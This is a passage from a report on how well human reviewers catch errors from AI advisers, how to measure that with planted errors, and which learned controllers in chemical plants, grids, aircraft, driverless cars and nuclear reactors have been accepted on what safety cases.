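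Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task, then offered advice and let them change their answers. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for a group of 702 members of the public. Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it.

Rosbach and colleagues counted only correct judgements that the AI overturned, which leaves out cases where the expert was already wrong and the AI was wrong too. Their low figures therefore do not mean that reviewers catch more than 90% of an AI's errors. An engineer who relies on review needs to know the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects.

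*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that had supposedly come from an AI, some of which contained planted errors. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A pump speed that looks normal but is wrong for tomorrow's heatwave is more like this last kind of error.

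AI errors can still mislead reviewers who have been trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult AI advice with errors planted in three of the cases, and the other half could consult advice without planted errors. The group with the planted errors scored 73.3% and the other group scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the three clean cases, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

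The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

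In the pathology study, time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI and seemed to make their errors larger, though it did not make them abandon correct estimates more often. These effects matter in a control room, where operators often have the least time for the most important decisions.

Explanations from the system do not reliably help reviewers catch its errors either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An engineer could find it harder to catch a bad pump speed when the network gives a fluent reason for it than when it gives none.

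### Evidence from control rooms and engineering

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes the experiment closest to work in a process plant. Two groups of about 24 people each ran a simulated chemical plant through several equipment failures, one with an AI adviser and one without. The AI group reacted faster and reported a lower workload, but it had lower situational awareness and scored worse at stabilising the plant. Both groups recovered the plant about equally well.

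People with the AI adviser looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures, and opened fewer displays of the plant. The paper treats opening fewer displays as a benefit, though it could also mean they checked less. The researchers assumed the AI's advice was close to ideal, so the experiment doesn't show whether operators would have caught bad advice.

Grid control rooms have only recently begun to use AI-based decision tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) names GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, as one of the first. Having to choose may encourage operators to compare the plans, but comparing them would not help if every plan relied on the same wrong forecast.

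Chip engineers rely less on a reviewer's attention. *Controlling Context* (2025) reports interviews with chip and software engineers, none of whom saw generative AI's inaccuracy as a reason not to use it. Verification takes more than half the effort of developing a chip, and it regularly catches mistakes, regardless of their source. The interviews did not measure how many errors get through, but they suggest that an engineer reviewing a learned controller should put more effort into tests and proofs than into reading its output.

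### Blame without control

If reviewers often can't catch a system's errors, holding them responsible for those errors may be unfair as well as ineffective. In the mid-2010s the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish began using the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

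One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argued that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. As a result, Green argued, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to frontline staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

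Both arguments apply more strongly to operators than to engineers. An operator who has a minute to approve each pump speed, on a system somebody else chose, has little real control. The engineer who sealed the station's specification had months to examine the network and could have demanded more tests or a conventional safety layer.

Defenders of sign-off can reply that liability motivates care, and that most experiments involve people with nothing to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. Several of the studies it covers found automation bias in online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of it, or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with accountability.

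*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* adds some support from everyday practice. In this randomised trial with real patients, the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's report were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the AI's assessments. But nobody planted errors, so the trial can't show how many they would have caught.

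Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, but the bonus was only £0.75, a poor substitute for the risk of losing a licence. In Lijo's model, increasing the loss from a missed error from 600 to 6,000 minutes lowers the error rate at which checking is worthwhile from 0.85% to 0.08%, so the reviewer would go back to checking the AI that errs once in 200 times.

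However, liability doesn't give the operator more time to find errors. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and the operator has one minute, the chance of finding it is 18%.

The argument that a named signatory can refuse to approve a system is convincing when the signatory is a licensed engineer and the system is not yet in service. If the engineer won't seal a town's specification, the town has to change the design or persuade another engineer to risk their licence. The argument is weaker for an employee working under the industrial exemption, because a manager can overrule the refusal.

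Operators can usually refuse a recommendation, but they usually can't refuse to use the system that produces it. Refusing a recommendation can be a mistake. Kahn and colleagues discuss the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In their experiment, both cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A company that punishes operators only for accepting bad recommendations will encourage them to refuse good ones.

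**Companies can design review better.** In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong let more wrong figures through than workers who only had to click "incorrect". Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Requiring a written reason for every refusal in a control room, but not for an approval, may have the same effect.

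The AI could also decline to give advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped overall but led to more missed cases. Because even a sensible design change can have a bad side effect, a company should test the version of the review that its staff will use.

### Measuring review with planted errors

The most direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test.

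An engineer can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain in a document. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in a supplier's test report, and the engineer finds 15 of them along with nine real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the engineer has found about three quarters of the real errors, so the report had about 12 and about three remain.

Errors planted to test reviewers are often too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the systems caught them all, and harder errors required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. A test for operators should likewise include recommendations that leave something out.

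A test of human review should include plenty of correct recommendations, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems, used one clean copy of each paper for every three with errors. It graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant and planted only a few in each flawed copy.

Suppose the pumping station's network only recommends a pump speed every ten minutes. To test the operator's review, the engineer adds software that occasionally replaces the recommendation with a wrong one. If the operator accepts it, the software blocks the command before it reaches the pumps. In case the blocking fails, the wrong speeds should stay within the limits that the worst-case calculations showed to be safe. More dangerous situations, such as a burst main, should be tested in a simulator.

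With one planted error in every 20 recommendations, the station could run 180 tests in 25 days. The results might be:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Share of the network's real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed far outside the usual range | 60 | 57 | 10% |
| Weekend speed on a weekday | 60 | 45 | 40% |
| Normal speed that ignores planned work on a main | 60 | 24 | 50% |

The operators caught 126 of the 180, or 70%. But the errors they find hardest are the ones the network makes most often. Weighting each row by its share of real errors gives:

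(0.1 × 95%) + (0.4 × 75%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 59.5%

With this many tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 67%. It would be wider if a few operators took most of the tests, because operators differ in how many errors they catch. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, for example, workers who were sceptical of AI caught more. The engineer should therefore spread the tests over all the operators and include night shifts.

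If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the network makes about ten errors a week, and the operators would catch six and accept four. Review would reduce the number of errors by a factor of 2.5. A SIL 1 safety function has to reduce risk by a factor of at least ten, so operators would have to catch at least 90% of the errors to match it. To show that catch rate at 95% confidence, they would have to catch 29 representative errors in a row.

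Human review can also block correct recommendations. In the same test, if operators refuse 5% of them, they turn down about 50 good pump speeds a week.

A second operator helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If each operator misses 40.5% of the errors, both would miss 21% of them rather than 16%, because they would tend to miss the same difficult kind. The 21% comes from multiplying within each row of the table before weighting. Two operators would therefore reduce errors by a factor of about five, and even that assumes the second decides without seeing the first one's answer.

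The measured catch rate may not last. Operators are likely to be more alert when they know they are being tested and when errors are more common than usual, so the station should keep planting a few errors after the trial ends. It can also check its ordinary records for signs that operators are becoming less careful. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, studied 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The plant's logs covered things like reaction times and the number of displays each person opened, and some measures from them helped predict whether a person would deal with an alarm successfully. If the pump operators begin approving recommendations without opening the tank display, they have probably stopped checking.

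The engineer should repeat the full test after every retraining, even if the network has improved, because operators will have less reason to stay alert when the network makes fewer mistakes.

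## Which learned controllers have been accepted, and on what safety case?

A learned controller has run part of a Japanese chemical plant for more than four years, and driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities. At the plant, conventional equipment is meant to prevent an accident if the controller fails. The cars rely on learned software to recognise people, so the software itself performs a safety function. The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada have not announced approval of any learned controller for a safety function.

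### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "the shutdown valve closes within two seconds". The evidence might be a record of 50 timed closures. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the testers used the same type of valve at full pressure. The safety case should also include any assumptions, such as that staff will keep servicing the valve.

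A safety case supports its main claim with smaller claims, so authors often draw it as a tree with the main claim at the top. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists the usual arguments for conventional systems: conformity with standards, successful earlier use, field tests, simulation and formal proof. A learned controller has few standards to conform to and little earlier use, so its case depends more on the other three.

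Take the pressure vessel from the earlier examples, with a frozen network in charge of ordinary pressure control. The company will accept at most one burst in 100,000 years. Its safety case could rest on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The network lets the pressure reach 12 bar at most twice a year | Tests and operating records | The gas, sensors and inlet valve stay the same |
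| The conventional controller stops nine out of ten of those rises | Tests on the plant and in simulation | It receives correct readings when it takes over |
| The shutdown system fails in at most 0.45% of emergencies | Hardware failure data and yearly tests | The pressure never rises faster than 0.8 bar a second |
| The relief valve fails in at most 1% of emergencies | Inspection records | Nothing blocks its outlet |

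The argument joins the claims by multiplying them:

2 × 0.1 × 0.0045 × 0.01 = 0.000009 bursts a year

That is about one burst in 111,000 years, which meets the target. This again assumes that failures are independent, so the case also needs a claim that the four parts share no sensors or power supplies.

The claim about the network is modest enough that eighteen months of operation without the pressure reaching 12 bar would support it at 95% confidence. If the network were the only protection, the company would need 300,000 years without a burst. A safety case can therefore make a learned controller acceptable by including other protection, which lowers the reliability that the controller must be shown to have.

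The company still has to run the vessel for those 18 months before it has the evidence. It could start by having operators approve each command, or by running the vessel at a lower pressure, and write a limited safety case for that stage. It could then extend the case as the results came in.

### What AMLAS adds for the learned part

The first claim in the table needs a case of its own, because operating records alone don't explain why the network should keep behaving well. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building one. They work at the University of York, and the method combines a development process with reusable patterns for the argument. It has six stages, which for the vessel might look like this:

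1. Define the network's job and surroundings. It sets the inlet valve, and other equipment takes over at 12 bar.
2. Turn the plant's safety needs into requirements for the network. It must keep the pressure below 12 bar during start-up, in cold weather, and with sensor errors of up to 0.3 bar.
3. Show that the data suit those requirements. If the records contain only two cold starts, the company has to collect or simulate more.
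4. Train the network, and record why the developers chose this type of model and these settings.
5. Verify the network with data its developers have not seen, and with proofs where possible.
6. Install it and check that it still meets the requirements on the plant's own computer. Staff then log every time the pressure reaches 12 bar.

At each stage of AMLAS, the developers produce documents and results that an assessor can examine. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) counts 34 of these in total. It applies AMLAS to a learned component that recognises pedestrians for an emergency braking system. The system ran only in a simulator, under a narrow set of driving conditions, so the paper is better evidence that developers can complete the process than that the system would be safe on a road.

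The acceptable error rate has to come from the safety case for the whole plant, as the limit of two events a year does here, because AMLAS does not set one. York wrote the method mainly for models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. A controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator needs a further claim that the simulator behaves like the plant, and its developers should test it in closed loop.

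### Arguing towards a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of safety cases is that a company writes one to show that its system is safe, so it tends to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection in 2011 and argued that analysts should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

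Learned controllers give a safety-case author even more room to produce a favourable result, because the author can choose the test data, the simulator and the definition of a failure. If a network handles 99.9% of simulated emergencies, an assessor needs to know who selected those emergencies before judging the result.

One response is to have an independent reviewer challenge the safety case, but this works only if the reviewer does the job. The Nimrod Review found that the project's independent adviser had signed off work without reading the reports. For a learned controller, a reviewer needs the model, the data, enough time to run new tests and the authority to refuse sign-off.

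Another reply, from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach, is to record in the safety case any "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. For the vessel, one might be that the simulator models cold starts incorrectly. Each defeater stays in the case until evidence resolves it or the company openly accepts the remaining risk. An assessor should be suspicious if the case for a new learned controller has no unresolved doubts.

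Defenders of safety cases can also point out that a company filling in a standard's checklist wants to pass just as much as one writing its own safety case. But the checklist stops the company from choosing the questions. A safety case organised around AMLAS keeps some of that protection, because an assessor can ask for each of the 34 items and notice if one is missing.

### A distillation column in Japan

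ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from chemicals with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's conventional controllers could not do this well.

The equipment maker Yokogawa supplied the learned controller that now sets the valves. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the companies introduced it. The controller first trained in a simulator built from plant data, so it did not experiment on the real column. Engineers then studied its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain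 an action or see an energy benefit. For six months before the controller operated the valves directly, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. A revised version started that April and ran for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials would officially adopt the controller. According to a manager at the plant, by 2026 it had been in service for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The companies say it uses about 40% less steam than manual control.

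The plant's owner accepted the controller, and neither company mentions needing a regulator's approval. However, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, Japan's industry ministry subsidised the trial, and a leading figure from each company had served on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety.

The ENEOS manager said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit the controller's commands, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems remain active. Operators can also switch the controller off and return to conventional control.

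There is substantial evidence that the controller performs well, but it all comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. Four years without a dangerous failure would support a rate of at most one such failure in about 16 months, at 95% confidence. IEC 61508 lets a company claim a rate as low as one in 11 years for ordinary control, far lower than this record supports. The record is good evidence for using the controller with independent protection, but only weakly supports using it as the protection.

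During the 35-day run, several operators phoned their managers to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves turned out to be good, but an operator who can't tell a clever move from a faulty one is not a reliable safeguard, so the interlocks matter more than the off switch.

### Voltage control in a Chinese province

Ruisheng Diao and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had installed a learned voltage controller in the grid control centre of Jiangsu province, China. Every five minutes, the software took a snapshot of the grid from the centre's main computer system and, in under a second, calculated settings that would keep voltages within limits and reduce the energy lost in the lines. The developers periodically retrained it with new data.

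State Grid, the company that runs the network, accepted the software for its own control room. The published evidence consists of calculations of how the software's chosen settings would have affected the grid, based on real snapshots of its state. Real snapshots are a better test than invented data, but the calculations do not show that the software operated equipment without a person approving its choices. In an advisory role, the software has operators to check its choices, and protective relays still disconnect faulty lines whatever it recommends. The project is therefore a weaker precedent for closed-loop control than its use in a working control centre suggests.

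### Aircraft

Aviation authorities have accepted ACAS Xa, a collision-avoidance system for airliners that uses large tables, rather than the neural networks that researchers use to test proof tools. Engineers modeled how aircraft move and assigned penalties to outcomes such as a collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer then calculated the best advice for each situation, and developers checked the result with simulated encounters and flight tests.

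No engineer chose the individual entries in ACAS Xa's tables, so it shares one of the main difficulties of a learned controller. But the entries came from an explicit model of the problem, and anyone can look one up. Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate the drone version's tables, because the networks took up less than 3 megabytes instead of about 2 gigabytes. The industry standard for the drone version still uses tables. On an airliner, ACAS Xa tells the pilots to climb or descend, and air traffic control should normally have kept the aircraft apart already.

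Neural networks that help pilots land have reached the stage of joint research with regulators. The Swiss company Daedalean developed a system that finds the runway in camera images and published studies of it with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2020 and 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration later took part in flight tests. The studies explored what evidence an applicant would need but did not approve the system. A pilot who can see the runway is a strong safeguard, but in fog the pilot can't see it, and the camera probably can't either.

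NASA has gone further in flight, but only in experiments. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all its normal flight controls, and the crew steered it to a crash landing at Sioux City using only the engines. The accident led NASA to develop automatic control by engine thrust, which it used to land an MD-11 in 1995. In the later F-15 trials described above, the neural network that helped the pilot cope with lost control surfaces kept learning during flight.

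NASA accepted the F-15 system for its own research flights, which did not have to meet the rules for carrying passengers. Ladkin quotes two NASA researchers who explained in 2010 that such controllers were then verified with very large numbers of randomised simulations. A test pilot on board could switch back to the ordinary controls. The aircraft also flew over a thinly populated part of the Mojave desert, where a crash was unlikely to hurt anyone on the ground. Airlines cannot limit their flights to such areas, so these research flights are weak evidence of whether a regulator would accept a controller that learns in service.

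### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest case of learned software performing a safety function in public, because no driver is there to brake if the software fails to detect a pedestrian.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide whether the vehicles may operate without a driver. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles and, for paid rides, a second permit from its Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day.

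Some companies have also published the outline of a safety case. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released its framework in 2021. The framework's main claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and the supporting claims cover matters such as what happens when a part fails. Waymo described its own approach in 2023. Outsiders can use these documents to judge the structure of the argument, but most of the evidence, including Aurora's tests of how its trucks respond to failures, remains private.

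Waymo's cars have backup computers, brakes and steering, and a separate collision-avoidance system. These protect passengers well if hardware fails, but less well if the software misunderstands a situation, because any backup that has to recognise a person will probably rely on machine learning too.

**Several acceptances have not lasted.** In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her, but the software kept reclassifying her during the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, and Uber's own system braked only a fraction of a second before impact. The safety driver did not react in time. According to Ladkin, Uber's 40 test cars had been involved in 37 incidents over the previous year and a half. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests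 that month.

Cruise lost its permission five years later. In October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe fallback after a collision, but here it caused further injuries. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

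A supplier can also withhold its agreement after the developer has accepted its own safety case. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025, after declaring its safety case complete. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which built the trucks. PACCAR was concerned about prototype parts in its vehicle, while Aurora maintained that the observer was not necessary for safety.

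### What nuclear regulators have said so far

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published joint principles on AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The principles are neither requirements nor official guidance, and acceptance by one regulator would not bind the others.

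The regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. They are most cautious about systems that could do serious harm and act too quickly for people to check. Such a system must either work properly or have something "more robust" to deal with its failures. A network that closed a reactor's shutdown valves would belong in this group. A tool that helps engineers design a safety system could do as much harm, but engineers would have time to check its output.

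The three regulators say that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. This is fair for large systems in changing conditions but overstated for a small frozen network with a clear task. In either case, regulators are likely to challenge an applicant who relies on a failure rate for the network.

The regulators suggest basing confidence on the rest of the system instead, such as conventional equipment that keeps an AI system's commands within a safe range. They also want designers to use the simplest suitable technology, which may mean not using AI.

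Their example of an indirect risk is an AI system that decides which maintenance a plant's turbine can do without. Cutting too much maintenance could cause more unexpected turbine stops, each of which may shut down the reactor and place another demand on its safety systems. The AI does not act on the reactor directly, but it affects risk in the same way as a poor pressure controller that keeps triggering the vessel's shutdown system.

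**Britain has tried out safety cases for machine learning without ruling on one.** ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two uses of machine learning, finding defects in X-ray images of welds and sorting radioactive waste. In both, the model does not change while in service. York's researchers took part, and the participants studied AMLAS as an example from other industries.

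The group drafted mock safety cases around three claims: that the requirements are good enough, that the system initially meets them, and that it will continue to meet them. The third claim is easy to neglect, and for the vessel's network it would cover ageing sensors, a new gas supply and retraining.

In the weld example, evidence can be hard to collect because nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds, so there are few pictures of real defects to train or test with. Developers may have to use artificial images or pictures from other industries, and then show that these resemble defects in nuclear welds. They also have to choose between more false alarms, which cause extra work, and more missed defects.

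ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with British rules, but stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position. In some of the applications, machine learning played a small part, and later steps would catch many of its mistakes. ONR also reported that nuclear installations still rarely use AI in operation, particularly in support of safety.

Research that ONR commissioned found no suitable way yet to assure safety where an AI failure would have serious consequences. It found combining AI with other technologies more promising. The accompanying route map, published on ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page, describes current AI technologies as immature and calls for research by the wider nuclear and AI industries.

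ONR sees an advantage in Britain's approach, which sets safety goals and lets companies argue how they meet them. This makes a learned controller easier to propose but no easier to justify, because the company must still show that it has reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. A company with a simple conventional alternative may struggle to show this.

ONR suggests that operators start with strict controls and relax them as they learn how the AI performs. This is sensible if operators need as much evidence to remove a control as they needed to install the AI. Otherwise, operators could take a few years without incident as a reason to remove the equipment that had kept the plant safe.

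The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised a similar exercise, in which participants wrote a mock safety case for AI that monitors power plants in real time (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026).

In October 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 guides. It found them generally sufficient for AI but identified eight kinds of gap. According to an NRC presentation, these include rules that imply a person will act manually and start-up test programmes that may leave out AI. Both gaps could apply to a learned controller.

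In February 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was considering whether to write a single guide to AI for both its own staff and licence applicants, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The NRC's overview of its external work on AI, updated in November 2026, covers research, workshops and international cooperation, and lists no approved learned controller.

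The nuclear industry's slow move to ordinary digital equipment suggests that approval of a learned safety function is some way off. RTO Insider's *NRC Approves 1st Digital Conversion of Nuclear Plant Safety Controls* (2026) reports on the Limerick power station in Pennsylvania and describes most of the American fleet as still largely analogue. Limerick's new controls are digital but not learned. For now, AI companies are offering commercial plants assistants, such as the one described in World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), rather than controllers.

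### A learned model at a research reactor

The closest thing to a nuclear precedent is an experiment at Purdue University's PUR-1, a tiny research reactor that produces about 10 kilowatts of heat. PUR-1 was the first American reactor that the NRC licensed to run on entirely digital controls, according to World Nuclear News' *US research reactor goes digital in licensing 'first'*.

Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2026 that a team had remotely and automatically adjusted the power of a research reactor in Indiana, using computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia (*Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*). The team began with a conventional automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor. The announcement does not make clear how far the learned model itself directed the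 power adjustments.

The reactor's design limits what any command can do. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a one-way link that lets data leave the reactor's control system but lets nothing back in. Commands go only to a separate experimental rig in the reactor pool that moves an auxiliary rod. The rod displaces a little water and slightly changes the number of neutrons. Commands cannot move the reactor's three control rods, and the safety system can shut the reactor down whatever command is sent.

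Idaho National Laboratory says this approach fits the NRC's requirements because it works alongside the safety controls and does not replace them. The laboratory does not mention a separate NRC approval of the learned model. US rules let operators of licensed reactors run some experiments without prior NRC approval, so this experiment may not have needed it.

The experiment demonstrates well how to contain a learned controller. Its safety argument would be almost the same if the model had chosen its commands at random, so the argument provides little evidence about the model. A controller restricted to such a weak rod would be of little use in a power reactor, and one that could make larger adjustments would need a different safety argument.

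### Safety functions and guarded controllers

| Case | Did the learned part perform a safety function? | Who accepted it | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS distillation column | No | The plant's owner | Limits on commands, interlocks, operators |
| Jiangsu voltage control | No | The grid company | Operators, protective relays |
| PUR-1 experiment | No | The research partners; no separate NRC approval announced | A weak auxiliary rod, the reactor's own safety system |
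| British weld and waste projects | Partly, by finding defects or sorting waste | Nobody yet; mock safety cases only | Later checks in the work process |
| Neural-network landing aid | It would in poor visibility | Nobody yet in the joint studies; research flights only | The pilot |
| NASA's F-15 trials | Yes, by keeping an impaired aircraft controllable | NASA, for research flights | The test pilot, ordinary controls, empty desert |
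| ACAS Xa collision avoidance | Yes, but with calculated tables instead of a neural network | Aviation authorities | Air traffic control, pilots |
| Driverless cars | Yes | The companies, and state agencies where permits apply | Backup hardware and collision avoidance, with no driver to take over |
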